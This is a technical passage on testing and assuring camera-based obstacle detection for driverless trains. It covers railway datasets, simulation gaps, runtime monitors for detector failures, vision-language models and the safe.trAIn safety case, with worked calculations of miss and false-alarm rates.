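A fairer test would keep some labelled objects out of training. OSDaR23 has labels for animals, drag shoes, flames and smoke, none of which are among RAIL-BENCH's classes. A tester could remove every image containing any of these from the training data, then count how often the whole system reacts to them, whatever class it assigns them. This would be only a rough check, because OSDaR23 has so few drag shoes and its scenes vary so little.

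### The R2DATO dataset

R2DATO, the European project that included the Dutch trial, released an open dataset in 2026. *Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) puts the real part at approximately 207 multi-sensor frames, but also counts 240 frames from Deutsche Bahn and 101 from the French railway SNCF, a total of 341. It does not explain the difference. *Complete Data Annotation* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2025) matches the lower total, listing about 106 German frames and 101 French ones. The dataset is tiny by either count, and having only eight scenes limits it more than having so few frames.

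The four German scenes all show stations, one of them at night. They contain 588 distinct objects, including 93 people, 13 trains, a pram and a bicycle, but no rocks, fallen trees or animals. The four French scenes were recorded within 37 minutes on one day in June 2024, with raindrops on the lens, which are useful because most collections avoid them.

Neumaier and colleagues used the German scenes to test whether training on one railway dataset helps on another. They fine-tuned one copy of Faster R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO, on OSDaR23 and another on RailGoerl24. When they tested each copy on held-out scenes from the dataset it was tuned on, average precision at 75% overlap rose by 181% on OSDaR23 and by 180% on RailGoerl24.

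Most of the gain disappeared on the R2DATO scenes. These scores run from 0 to 1, and a dash marks a class the comparison did not cover.

| Detector | Person | Train | Bicycle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO only | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.173 |
| Fine-tuned on OSDaR23 | 0.281 | 0.027 | – | 0.154 |
| Fine-tuned on RailGoerl24 | 0.356 | – | 0.000 | 0.178 |

Each average covers people and one other class. Fine-tuning on OSDaR23 made the detector slightly better at detecting trains but clearly worse at detecting people, so its average fell below that of the detector not tuned on railway data. Neumaier and colleagues attribute the poor result for trains to darkness, distance and trains that look very different from those in OSDaR23.

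The loss was largest for people who appeared medium-sized in the image, for whom the score fell from 0.146 to 0.057. With the long-range camera used in earlier examples, a standing person appears that size at roughly 65 to 200 m, the most important range for a train moving at 40 km/h. All three detectors scored zero for people who appeared smaller.

The bicycle result is almost meaningless because Neumaier and colleagues counted only two instances in the test. These may be the same bicycle seen twice, since the release lists only one distinct bicycle. The small gain in detecting people after training on RailGoerl24, from 0.345 to 0.356, could easily be due to chance because the scenes contain only 93 people.

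The benchmark excluded the French scenes because SNCF had labelled them under different rules. About half of their 207 frames have raindrops on the lens, so none of these scores measures how a detector copes with raindrops.

In RAIL-BENCH, fine-tuning improved the detection of people at locations absent from the training data, which seems to contradict these results. But its training and test images came from the same mix of sources, and one team set the labelling rules for both. OSDaR23 provides less than three minutes of data from one city, and a detector tuned on it may adapt to those cameras and trains instead of to railways in general. This suggests that keeping test locations out of the training data is necessary but not enough. A railway should also test on images from cameras and days not used in training, and should distrust any improvement measured only within one dataset.

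The detector trained only on COCO was poor at finding the bicycles in RailGoerl24. Neumaier and colleagues suspect that it had learned to expect bicycles on roads or next to people. Fine-tuning helped greatly, but all the bicycle images come from two videos at the same site, which differ little except that the bicycle stands on the track in one and lies on the rails in the other. The improvement may therefore not extend to another bicycle on another line.

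### How people make staged and simulated scenes

At Görlitz, the train always moved away from the actors. This kept them safe, but people in the recordings get smaller instead of larger. Playing the video backwards would make the train appear to approach, but anyone walking would appear to move backwards. Tagiew and colleagues therefore rule out the recordings for software that uses movement between images to interpret an approach.

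To save up to 60% of the manual work, a program drew the first boxes around the actors and annotators then corrected them. This is sensible, but people whom the program missed are the most likely to remain unlabelled. If they do, a detector that also misses them would not score any lower on a test set built from these data.

Simulation avoids the danger. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Perform Simulation with Initial Implementation of the Data Factory* (2024) describes synthetic sensor data as essential for training and validating the models. For R2DATO, engineers built a three-dimensional model of the Hamburg S-Bahn line between Rothenburgsort and Bergedorf. They placed an obstacle on the simulated track and ran a virtual train with three cameras and a lidar along it. Because the position of every simulated object is known, the software can draw exact bounding boxes without an annotator.

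The team simulated a van, a trolley, a rock and some pallets as obstacles, in runs of 30 seconds each that total two minutes. All four obstacles are stationary because simulating movement would have required more computing power and modelling. Only the van belongs to one of RAIL-BENCH's seven classes, so the other three could be used to test how a detector responds to unfamiliar objects. But Neumaier and colleagues ran their benchmark only on real images, so their results do not show whether a detector would have found any of the four.

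A simpler method is to paste objects into real photographs, as Tian and colleagues did with cows and stones. This keeps the background real, but shadows, edges and lighting may reveal that the object was pasted in. Both pasting and simulation cover only objects that someone has thought of.

### Measuring the gap between simulated and real images

Simulated images differ from real ones in many small details, such as lens flaws, dirt, noise and the texture of ballast. A detector may depend on details that people don't notice. In the R2DATO simulation, the engineers also reduced the output quality to keep the program stable. Whether these differences matter has to be measured, and the right measurement depends on what the images are for.

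If developers want to train on simulated images, they can train the same network twice, once on real images and once on simulated ones, and test both versions on the same real images:

training gap = AP after real training − AP after simulated training

They should also try a mixture, since simulated images may add something useful even if they cannot replace real ones.

A simulator used for testing should make the detector fail in the same scenes as it does in reality, so comparing average scores is not enough. Suppose a team rebuilds 200 real scenes in a simulator, and the detector misses the person in ten of the real scenes and ten of the simulated ones. The miss rates are identical, but if the detector misses the person in both versions of only one scene, the simulator has failed to predict which situations are dangerous, and the matching rates may be a coincidence.

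Hamburg would be a good place to try this because OSDaR23 contains real recordings from Bergedorf station, at one end of the simulated line. A team could render the same views and compare the results scene by scene. It could then record a real pallet on a closed track and simulate the same scene. Nobody is likely to stage a real crane fall, so the team would have to assume that the gap between real and simulated results measured on pallets also holds for cranes.

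R2DATO's closest evidence on the gap between simulated and real images is its transfer result. The detector tuned on OSDaR23 lost accuracy on people, even though both datasets consist of real images from German railways. Simulated images have the same differences in place and equipment, plus the flaws of the simulation. The result is a reason for caution, but it does not measure the gap. The safe.trAIn project did not resolve its own concern about synthetic data, as a later section explains.

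### The European data factory

No railway or manufacturer can collect enough data alone, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Data Factory*. In 2022, the German rail sector began building a facility to collect, label, simulate and share sensor data. A 2023 study with the French and Dutch railways examined linking such facilities across Europe. Some R2DATO partners worried that a central body might monopolise the data, so the current plan is for separate national facilities with common formats and interfaces.

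Common formats would have helped R2DATO, which had to leave SNCF's images out of its benchmark. Access is another obstacle, because the R2DATO dataset is free for research but commercial users, including the manufacturers that would build the trains, need a separate agreement.

Quality ratings can also overstate how representative a dataset is. SNCF developed an "AI Readiness Score" that rates datasets from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how well they represent real operations. Neumaier and colleagues report that OSDaR23 received 5 out of 5. The score may be fair for the dataset's documentation and range of sensors, but a recording of 426 m of railway in one city cannot represent the operations of a national network.

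The facility's most valuable contribution could be recordings of rare events from ordinary service. Trains would record continuously and transfer the data by radio at fixed points, where software would sort it, discard part of it and send the rest to a data centre. Digitale Schiene Deutschland expects software to search the recordings for useful material, such as wild animals or heavy snow. It also shows a method that looks for objects near the track without identifying what they are.

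This sorting could remove the scenes that testers lack. If the software keeps only images of objects it recognises, it will save many images of deer and discard the only one of a scaffold. A safer rule would also keep a random sample of ordinary running and everything recorded shortly before a driver brakes hard or sounds the horn unexpectedly, whatever the software found in the images.

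## Can a system recognise that a scene is unfamiliar?

No test set contains every scene, so designers also want a warning when the detector cannot handle one. A runtime monitor works alongside the detector and assesses whether its result for each image is reliable enough for the train to use.

A network may cope with an unfamiliar scene and fail on an ordinary one. It often gets some of its training images wrong too, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it discards, not by how well it picks out images unlike the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing, draws on their work.

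This argument is sound, but on a railway it depends on what counts as a mistake. If a closed-set detector returns an empty list for a rock on the rails, that output is correct according to its labels. A monitor trained to predict labelled mistakes could therefore learn to treat rocks as harmless. Safety depends on whether the list omits anything in the train's path.

### Monitoring the ODD

The simplest monitors check the operating conditions rather than the detector. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), European aviation guidance distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Monitoring the operational design domain (ODD) is a form of input monitoring, and on a train it would cover speed, position on an approved line, light, rain and the state of the sensors.

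Speed and position are easy to check, because the train already measures them. Visibility is harder, but the train can compare what its camera detects with a map of fixed objects. Suppose the map lists catenary poles every 60 m, but the camera finds them only up to 200 m ahead on a straight track. Something is limiting the view, and the train could slow to about 55 km/h, from which it can stop within 200 m under the earlier braking assumptions. However, a tall pole against the sky is easier to find than a person in dark clothes, so this check can overestimate how far away the camera would detect a person.

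Like the ODD itself, such checks do nothing about a fallen crane boom.

### Scores from the detector's own output

The cheapest way to monitor the detector itself is to use its confidence:

uncertainty = 1 − highest class confidence

In the earlier example, the uncertainty is only 8% for the fallen boom labelled as a catenary pole, and also for an object that scored 10 lower on everything. Another common measure keeps the overall level of the scores:

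S = ln(sum of e^z over all classes and background)

S is 5.1 for the boom and −4.9 for the object that matches everything poorly, so a threshold of 0 would flag that object but still accept the boom. It would probably also accept a rock, because training has raised the background score for rocks.

Other monitors check the output over time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes one that looks for implausible sizes and positions, labels that flip and objects that vanish. If a person becomes a pole for two images and then a person again, there is good reason to distrust the label. But if the detector never reports the boom, the output contains no inconsistency for the monitor to detect.

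Open-set detectors are designed to report objects of unknown classes directly. *OoDDINO* (2025), a paper on road scenes, notes that the diversity and quality of training data still limit these detectors.

### Distance from known examples

A network converts each part of an image into a list of numbers, called features. It treats parts with similar features as alike. A monitor can store the features of familiar examples and measure how far a new image's features are from them.

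Many versions first average the features over the whole image. This works for fog, snow or a faulty camera, which affect the whole image. But a person 110 m away covers about 0.03% of the long-range camera's image, so averaging almost erases them, as it would a rock of the same size.

PROWL, by Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, compares each part of the image separately. It takes its features from DINOv2, a general vision network trained on 142 million images without labels, and works as follows:

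1. Someone lists the object classes to expect and supplies a few outlined examples of each, typically 5 to 20.
2. The software averages the features inside each outline and stores them.
3. For each part of a new image, it finds the highest similarity v to any stored example.
4. It rescales v and flags the parts that match poorly:

unfamiliarity = 1 − (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

If v_min and v_max come from the image itself, as the formula suggests, the least familiar part always scores 1. That is above the default threshold of 0.55, so the method would flag something in every image, including one of an empty track.

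A second network, CutLER, outlines everything that looks like a separate object. PROWL then flags an outlined object only if most of it is unfamiliar.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested PROWL with and without CutLER's outlines on railway images from RailSem19, to which an image generator had added unexpected objects. The known classes were train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, here counted over pixels, and runs from 0 to 100. PROWL alone scored 14.3, largely because it flagged vegetation and buildings. With CutLER's outlines it scored 90.4.

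That is a large improvement, but the test was probably easy. The generator worked by replacing an object already in the picture, so it was poorly suited to adding one to an empty stretch of track. On photographs of real obstacles on roads, many small and distant, the same combination scored only 53.3. The outlines solve the vegetation problem by treating plants as background, but this might hide a fallen tree. The list of classes also needs care. In one ordinary railway image, PROWL flagged a parked car because nobody had listed cars.

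The project safe.trAIn, whose verdict on monitoring comes in the next section, helped to fund this work.

### Comparing the scene with an empty track

Another family of monitors learns what a clear track looks like. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Developers train it only on clear track, so it should rebuild rails and ballast well and obstacles badly. The monitor then measures the difference between the original x and the rebuilt image x̂:

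reconstruction error = ‖x − x̂‖

The system raises an alarm where the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, describe a known weakness: the network may accurately rebuild an obstacle that shares simple features with normal scenes. Detection can also fail when the network does not rebuild the obstacle. If it replaces a grey coat with grey ballast, the two images differ very little.

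Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, found that methods that rebuild the image have problems with small objects and objects the colour of the track. Their own method does not rebuild the image. It trains a network to distinguish track from 1.28 million crops of everyday photographs, using only a patch of 21 × 21 pixels around each point. This prevents the network from classifying something as track just because it lies between two rails. The method treats anything inside the known outline of the track that does not look like track as an anomaly.

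A combined method, also tested, uses one network to generate an obstacle-free version of the scene and another to judge where the original differs from that version in meaning rather than colour. The test set, FishyRails, contains 7,142 railway images with objects pasted into them.

| Method | AUROC | F1 for locating the object |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, pixel differences | 0.686 | 0.498 |
| Autoencoder, structural differences | 0.737 | 0.429 |
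| Student–teacher networks | 0.594 | 0.458 |
| Ordinary deep network (DeepLabV3) | 0.817 | 0.535 |
| Small patches | 0.926 | 0.863 |
| Generated obstacle-free scene, best AUROC | 0.936 | 0.838 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. An object counted as correctly located if the centre of the area the software flagged fell inside the object's box.

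The small-patch result is the best evidence so far that a camera can find objects without a list of classes, but it may overstate how well this would work on a real train. The network learned to separate pictures taken from trains from everyday photographs, and the pasted objects also came from everyday photographs, so it may partly be detecting the source of the picture. Brucker and colleagues reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by smoothing the edges and matching brightness and blur. The test also used a labelled outline of the track, which an onboard system would have to derive from a map and the train's position. The scores do not include a false-alarm rate on long stretches of clear track, and sandy ground between the rails, which was rare in the training images, did cause false alarms.

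### Predicting that the detector has missed someone

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train a monitor on the detector's actual misses. It compares two views of the same image. One comes from the internal features of the detector YOLOv8, and the other from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. Trained networks turn each view into 64 numbers, a and b, and the monitor computes their cosine similarity:

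s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training raises s towards 1 for images in which YOLOv8 found everybody, and lowers s for images in which it missed someone. In use, the monitor rejects an image if s is below a threshold.

The main test used 2,693 photographs of people from COCO, a collection of everyday images, and none showed a railway scene. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the monitor should reject about one in twenty of the images in which the detector had found everybody. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted.

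The paper defines the share of failures caught but does not tabulate it, and the second figure is a different measure. A lower limit can be calculated from the numbers. If the accepted images contain a share A of all the people, the people detected in those images, 0.845 × A, cannot exceed the 0.643 detected overall, so A is at most 0.76. The people missed in those images are at most 0.155 × 0.76, or 11.8% of everyone, out of 35.7% missed in total. So at least 67% of the missed people were in images that the monitor rejected.

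Methods based on distance or on other statistics of YOLOv8's features did far worse, raising recall only to 65.1–65.5%, little more than rejecting images at random would achieve.

The advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar images. Zimmermann and colleagues used the same threshold on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and images of bad weather. Average recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, so the detector still missed about two-thirds of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The paper's results support its concluding figure of 85% only for familiar images, although the conclusion applies it to new kinds of image as well. In bad weather, the category closest to railway use, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%.

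The monitor is also not trained to react to a rock. Its training labels covered only missed people, and Zimmermann and colleagues present its insensitivity to novelty that doesn't affect finding people as an advantage. A railway could add missed rocks to the labels, but someone would still have to think of each object in advance.

| Monitor | Unknown object on the track | Unusual image as a whole |
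|---|---|---|
| ODD checks | No | Yes, if a sensor measures the condition |
| Detector confidence | Only if it resembles no class, background included | Sometimes |
| Feature distance, whole image | Rarely, unless it is large | Yes |
| Feature distance, part by part | Yes, if it is large enough | Yes, often with many false alarms |
| Comparison with empty track | Yes, within the track outline | Yes, including harmless changes |
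| Failure prediction | Only for the kinds of miss in its training | Partly |

### Asking a general model about the scene

Designers can also ask the vision-language models described earlier about the scene. RailVQA, the question set by Zhang and colleagues, has 20,000 questions about single images and 1,168 about short videos. Their framework first runs a small detector and logs its findings, then selects a few images and passes them to the large model with the log. The table gives the video results.

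| System | Multiple-choice answers correct | Overall score out of 100 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 alone | 67.2% | 60.6 | 5.8 |
| InternVL3.5 in the framework | 75.4% | 67.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-VL alone | 84.4% | 71.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL in the framework | 84.9% | 76.6 | 10.3 |

The overall score should be treated with some caution because one Qwen model wrote the questions and reference answers, another marked the replies, and a third achieved the best result, although people reviewed all the video questions. The multiple-choice results do not depend on a marker's judgement, and on those the framework barely helped Qwen3-VL.

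Zhang and colleagues report their model's speed in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second but don't give a response time. The model's published answer about a bicycle on the track is about 100 words long, which would take at least ten seconds at 10.3 tokens per second. In ten seconds, a train covers 110 m at 40 km/h and 280 m at 100 km/h. A shorter answer would come sooner, but the model would still have to process the images. Zhang and colleagues expect the delay to limit direct use on trains.

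The paper uses a bicycle lying across a rail as its example of detecting an unfamiliar object. The small detector outputs "No objects" for all 20 images. The framework then adds a warning to the large model's instructions that the detector is unreliable and often misses things such as bicycles, rocks and debris. The warning includes an instruction to look for anomalies in the images. When asked what "dynamic event" is occurring on the tracks, the model answers that a bicycle is lying across the left rail.

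This shows that the model can find a bicycle in a picture after reading that there may be one, but it is weak evidence that the system recognised an unfamiliar scene. The warning appears whenever more than 80% of the log entries are empty, which is nearly always the case on a quiet line, so a clear track would trigger it just as a bicycle does. If passengers on a nearby platform were visible in most of the images, too few entries would be empty to trigger the warning, even with the bicycle still on the rail.

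A better test would use the same instructions on several thousand scenes without obstacles and count the false reports of obstacles. It would then repeat the bicycle scene with a neutral question and no list of examples. A pallet would be a fairer test object than a bicycle because the warning does not mention pallets.

Another of the paper's examples shows why the model's explanations should be checked too. The model's answer cites the log as confirmation that everyone is moving right, but the printed part of the log includes a person moving left.

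CogRail, by Tian and colleagues, tests whether models can judge an object's position, movement and threat. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would get about 33% right. Without railway training, the best of five models averaged 48.2%. On one version of the threat test, that model recognised only 8% of serious threats.

Training on all three tasks together helped a great deal. In that version, LLaMA-3.2-Vision recognised 94.7% of serious threats, and 56.3% of its "serious" verdicts were correct. Those percentages are consistent with it recognising 18 of 19 serious threats and wrongly calling 14 other cases serious. In another version, Yi-VL recognised every serious threat, but it did so by calling far too many things serious, and only 26% of its "serious" verdicts were correct.

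In both datasets, a box already marks the object in question, so CogRail tests how well a model judges an object that it did not have to find. Tian and colleagues report no response times.

### How many false alarms can a train tolerate?

Few of these results show how often a monitor would interrupt a train. Of the 68 studies of railway anomaly detection that Bouketta and colleagues reviewed, 18 reported AUROC, which can look good when real events are very rare. Only five reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which the reviewers consider more suitable, and only seven reported how long the software takes.

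At ten images a second, the 5% false-alarm rate in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. Even the rate in the earlier example, one in 10,000 images, would mean 3.6 an hour. If the train meets one avoidable obstacle in 10,000 hours, as assumed earlier, that lower rate would produce 36,000 false alarms for each avoidable obstacle.

Tracking reduces the number. The software links detections in successive images by position and movement, and reacts only when the same object has appeared in k images in a row. Suppose 3.6 new false alarms start each hour, and each persists into the next image with probability r. Then:

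false alarms per hour = 3.6 × r^(k−1)

The extra delay is (k − 1)/10 seconds. The table shows how many images the rule needs to reach one false alarm in 10,000 hours, which Tagiew adopts as the limit for needless emergency stops.

| Chance of persisting into the next image | False alarms per hour with k = 3 | Images needed for the limit | Added delay | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
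| 0.01% (independent) | 0.00000004 | 3 | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 10% | 0.04 | 6 | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| 50% | 0.9 | 17 | 1.6 s | 44 m |
| 90% | 2.9 | 101 | 10 s | 280 m |

Three images would be enough if false alarms occurred at random from one image to the next. But a shadow across the rails or a raindrop on the lens stays where it is, so the last two rows are probably more realistic for the alarms that matter. A shadow may also mislead every train that passes on a sunny afternoon.

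The rule delays real detections by more than the table shows, because a detector does not find a distant person in every image. If it has a 90% chance of finding the person in each image, independently of the others, six detections in a row take about 0.9 seconds on average. At 50%, they take nearly 13 seconds. A looser rule requires six detections in the last ten images. At the same 50%, it has a 38% chance of confirming the person within the first second, compared with 5% for six in a row.

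The software must also decide when to forget an object. In Zhang and colleagues' method, it keeps a lost object in memory for a short time and restores its identity if something of the same class reappears nearby. This bridges brief gaps in detection but also makes false alarms last longer.

### What can the train do after an alarm?

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a "minimal risk maneuver" or a question to a human operator. A train cannot pull over as a car might. A monitor that can stop the train has the same effect as an extra channel in the voting schemes described earlier, and it adds false stops of its own.

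The best response depends on what the alarm is about and how far away it is.

| Response | When it fits | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Save the recording | Every alarm | Storage |
| Keep a standing train where it is | Before departure | A short delay |
| Sound the horn | A possible person ahead | Noise |
| Slow down | Poor visibility or a degraded sensor | Lost time |
| Ask a remote operator | An unclear object with distance to spare | The operator's attention |
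| Stop with the service brake | An unexplained object beyond emergency braking distance | A blocked line |
| Emergency brake | A solid object in the path at close range | Possible injuries and a blocked line |

Holding a standing train is the least disruptive of the strong responses. At Taichung, even a vague alarm about the view ahead could have been enough to hold the train.

Slowing down works well against fog or rain. If the train relies on its lidar only up to 100 m, it can stop within that distance from about 38 km/h under the earlier assumptions. Each kilometre at that speed takes about a minute longer than at 100 km/h, which is a reasonable delay in fog but a serious one if it happens 3.6 times an hour on a clear day. Slowing does not solve the problem of an object close ahead. Braking from 100 to 38 km/h at 0.7 m/s² takes about 25 seconds and 470 m, so the train would reach an object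 300 m away well before it had slowed to 38 km/h.

A remote operator can recognise things that no monitor can, but needs time. The control room at Taichung took six seconds just to answer the attendant's call, and a train at 100 km/h covers 170 m in that time. In the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied, 3.6 alarms an hour on every train would add up to about 3,700 a day, which would take operators more than 60 hours at one minute each. Operators who see thousands of harmless shadows are also likely to approve the next picture too quickly.

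An emergency stop is the right response to a solid object close ahead, but it can cause falls on board and leave the train in a tunnel or on a long bridge, where evacuation is hard. Passengers who wait too long may climb down onto the next track, where other trains are running. The train could use its map to avoid stopping in such places after an uncertain alarm, provided it still stops for a confirmed obstacle.

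Stopping is sometimes the wrong response. If smoke from a burning embankment drifts across the line, it may be safer for a train to pass through slowly than to stand in it with several hundred people on board. A monitor that reports only that the view is unfamiliar gives the same alarm for smoke as for a crane boom, so the train needs another sensor, or a person, to tell them apart.

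## How is the evidence joined into a safety case?

Test results, redundant channels and runtime monitors each support only part of the claim that a driverless train is safe. A safety case joins them into an argument that starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Railways already write safety cases for signalling equipment, following the European standard EN 50129. The smaller claims are harder to choose for a learned detector, because nobody can specify every scene it must handle.

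The safe.trAIn project, which set the 1% target described earlier, made one of the best-documented attempts at such a safety case. From January 2022 to March 2025, its 16 partners, led by Siemens and including three TÜV inspection companies, built a prototype to detect people and large obstacles ahead of a regional train and wrote an example safety case for it. They never meant the case to be complete, according to Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß.

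The safety case combines five kinds of support: a development process suited to perception, redundancy between different sensors and methods, an understanding of why the system reacts as it does, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. The partners expected each to make up for weaknesses in the others. This works if the weaknesses differ, but an object nobody thought of will probably be missing from the training data, the test scenes and the trials of the monitor.

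Evidence about why a network reacts as it does can be hard to interpret. In the keynote talk *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) describes a test of which visual concepts a network uses to recognise an obstacle. "Vehicle on the rail" and "person on the rail" got identical scores, which Zeller takes as a sign that the network was responding to something in the surroundings they share. If so, it might miss a person in unusual surroundings. Zeller notes that no clear guidelines exist for interpreting such scores, so an expert has to decide whether this result is a problem.

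### The 22 concerns

The project compiled a list of 22 "AI safety concerns" to decide what the case must show about each learned component. These are problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) names a way to deal with most of them. The table groups the concerns by the kind of evidence the paper proposes.

| Proposed evidence | Concerns |
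|---|---|
| Measurements on the trained model | Overfitting or underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Checks on the data | Biased data; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; poor division into training and test sets |
| Documents and reviews | Inadequate ODD; poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient documentation; too little transparency for those affected; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design |
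| Integration work and tests on the hardware or in the field | Hardware problems; integration problems; problems with operational data |
| None sufficient so far | Gap between synthetic and real data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| None, because the project considered it irrelevant | Concept drift |

Seventeen of the 22 concerns therefore have a proposed method. That count is a poor measure of progress, because a proposed method may not produce convincing results and some concerns are more important than others. The four without sufficient evidence include those that matter most for unfamiliar scenes.

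### Following one concern to a test result

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how to turn a general concern into something an assessor can check. Their example is the track detector, a network that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. For lack of robustness, the chain runs as follows:

1. **Concern.** The detector may become unreliable when conditions change.
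2. **Railway-specific goal.** It must cope with the disturbances that the ODD allows. The team lists six: sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion.
3. **Verifiable requirement.** For each disturbance i, the detector's score on a set of test images Dᵢ must reach a threshold vᵢ.
4. **Metric.** The score is the mean overlap between the track that the detector marks and the track that annotators marked.
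5. **Threshold.** Experts set vᵢ in advance, considering how likely and how serious the disturbance is.
6. **Evidence.** The team runs the test and records whether score(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i.

The overlap is calculated as it is for boxes in RAIL-BENCH, but using the marked pixels. If the annotator marked 10,000 pixels and the detector 9,000, with 8,000 in common, the overlap is 8,000/11,000, or 73%. The detector would pass at a threshold of 70% but fail at 75%.

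The published example gives no numbers for the thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues want safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts to set them together, and warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

In a camera image, for example, straight, level track narrows towards the horizon, so the share of its pixels beyond a given distance falls with the square of that distance. If the camera sees the track from 20 m onwards, only (20/110)², or about 3%, of the track's pixels lie beyond 110 m, the stopping distance from 40 km/h used earlier. A detector that lost all the track beyond 110 m in heavy rain could still score about 97%. It would pass almost any threshold, yet it couldn't show whether a person at the stopping distance was on the track. The experts could set a separate threshold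 for distant track, but only if they noticed the problem.

Real images of every disturbance are scarce, so the method alters ordinary ones, for example by changing their brightness and contrast. Tests on these images are useful only if artificial rain, for instance, affects the detector much as real rain does. The gap between synthetic and real data is one of the concerns the project could not resolve, so the robustness evidence is weaker than the table of concerns suggests, at least for disturbances tested only with altered images.

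Lack of robustness leads to two further goals. The first is to argue that the safety case need not cover deliberate attacks with doctored images, because the project judged them extremely unlikely in its risk analysis. The second is to search for weaknesses outside the six listed disturbances. That search is worthwhile, but finding nothing would be evidence only about the kinds of weakness it could detect.

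### One cycle for the train and its data

The EN 50126 standard describes how railways manage safety over a system's whole life, but does not cover how to train a network. The project therefore joined three processes: system development under EN 50126, the handling of data and models, and safety assurance, which also follows EN 50126. Zeller and Schnitzer assign each concern to the stage where it arises or where somebody can deal with it. In simplified form, the cycle has six stages:

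1. Engineers define the system, its requirements and its ODD.
2. They collect and label data, check its quality and divide it into training and test sets.
3. They train the model and measure its performance, robustness and explainability.
4. They build the model into the train's software, check its speed on the real hardware and test the whole system.
5. An independent assessor examines the safety case, and the train enters service if the case is accepted.
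6. The operator monitors the system, and any change to the model or data starts another round.

Meller and colleagues require every such change to go through the entire assurance process immediately. Software repeats the calculations and updates the affected parts of the safety case. This prevents the easy mistake of installing a new model while the safety case still contains the old one's results.

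### What must be proved again after retraining?

Suppose a railway retrains its detector with pictures of electric scooters. The table applies the project's rule to the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| ODD | Stands if the operating conditions are the same |
| Labelling rules | Stand, but somebody must check the new labels |
| Balance and division of the data | Check again, including for overlap with the test set |
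| Robustness and explainability | Measure again for every condition |
| Miss rate | Test again with encounters that did not influence the training |
| Redundancy | Check again whether the channels miss the same obstacles |
| Runtime monitor | Recalibrate if it uses the detector's scores or features |
| Speed on the train's computer | Repeat a short test, even if the network's structure is unchanged |

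Testing only scooters would not be enough, because a model that has learned to recognise them may have become worse at something else. In the RAIL-BENCH results described earlier, further training on railway images lowered YOLO11's score for bicycles while improving its scores for the other six classes.

Automation helps a lot with repeated measurements, but Zeller and Schnitzer note that software cannot generate evidence from reviews and experts must interpret some of the measurements. Automation also can't supply new encounters, and each test of the 1% target with no misses allowed takes 299 of them. If the railway retrained the model four times a year and tested eight conditions separately each time, it would need 9,568 new encounters a year.

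Examples used to improve a model are useless for its next test, though it will be tempting to reuse them. Zeller's diagram of the project's software shows it storing the examples that the model got wrong and loading them again later, which is an efficient way to improve the model.

### Four concerns without sufficient evidence

**Synthetic data.** Schnitzer and colleagues propose two requirements for simulated images. The detector's average score must be similar on real and simulated images:

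|score(real) − score(synthetic)| ≤ ε

The network's internal activity must also be similar for real and simulated images, because comparing scores depends heavily on which images the team chooses. The experts again set the limits. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no published work that adequately shows there is no gap between the two kinds of image, and safe.trAIn could not show this either. A detector might meet both requirements and still fail in different scenes in the simulator than on the railway, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of simulated images.

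**Corner cases.** The developers would need a way to find unusual cases within the ODD and show that the detector handles them. In service, they would also need a monitor that reliably recognises scenes unlike the training data. The project's candidate was PROWL, the monitor described in the previous section. *safe.trAIn*, the final report of the research organisation Fraunhofer, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, shows PROWL flagging a person, a car and a shopping trolley in images based on recordings from a railway site in Berlin.

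PROWL also flagged a small signal between the tracks, because nobody had listed signals as expected objects. Weiß and colleagues count this as correct, and it is by PROWL's rules, but a train that braked for signals as if they were obstacles would be unusable. They add that the dummies used at the site often do not match the real images from which PROWL learned its known classes. PROWL may therefore have flagged the "person" partly because the dummy did not look like a real person. These results are individual pictures rather than measured detection rates, and Zeller and Schnitzer still list reliable recognition of unfamiliar scenes among the things the safety case needs.

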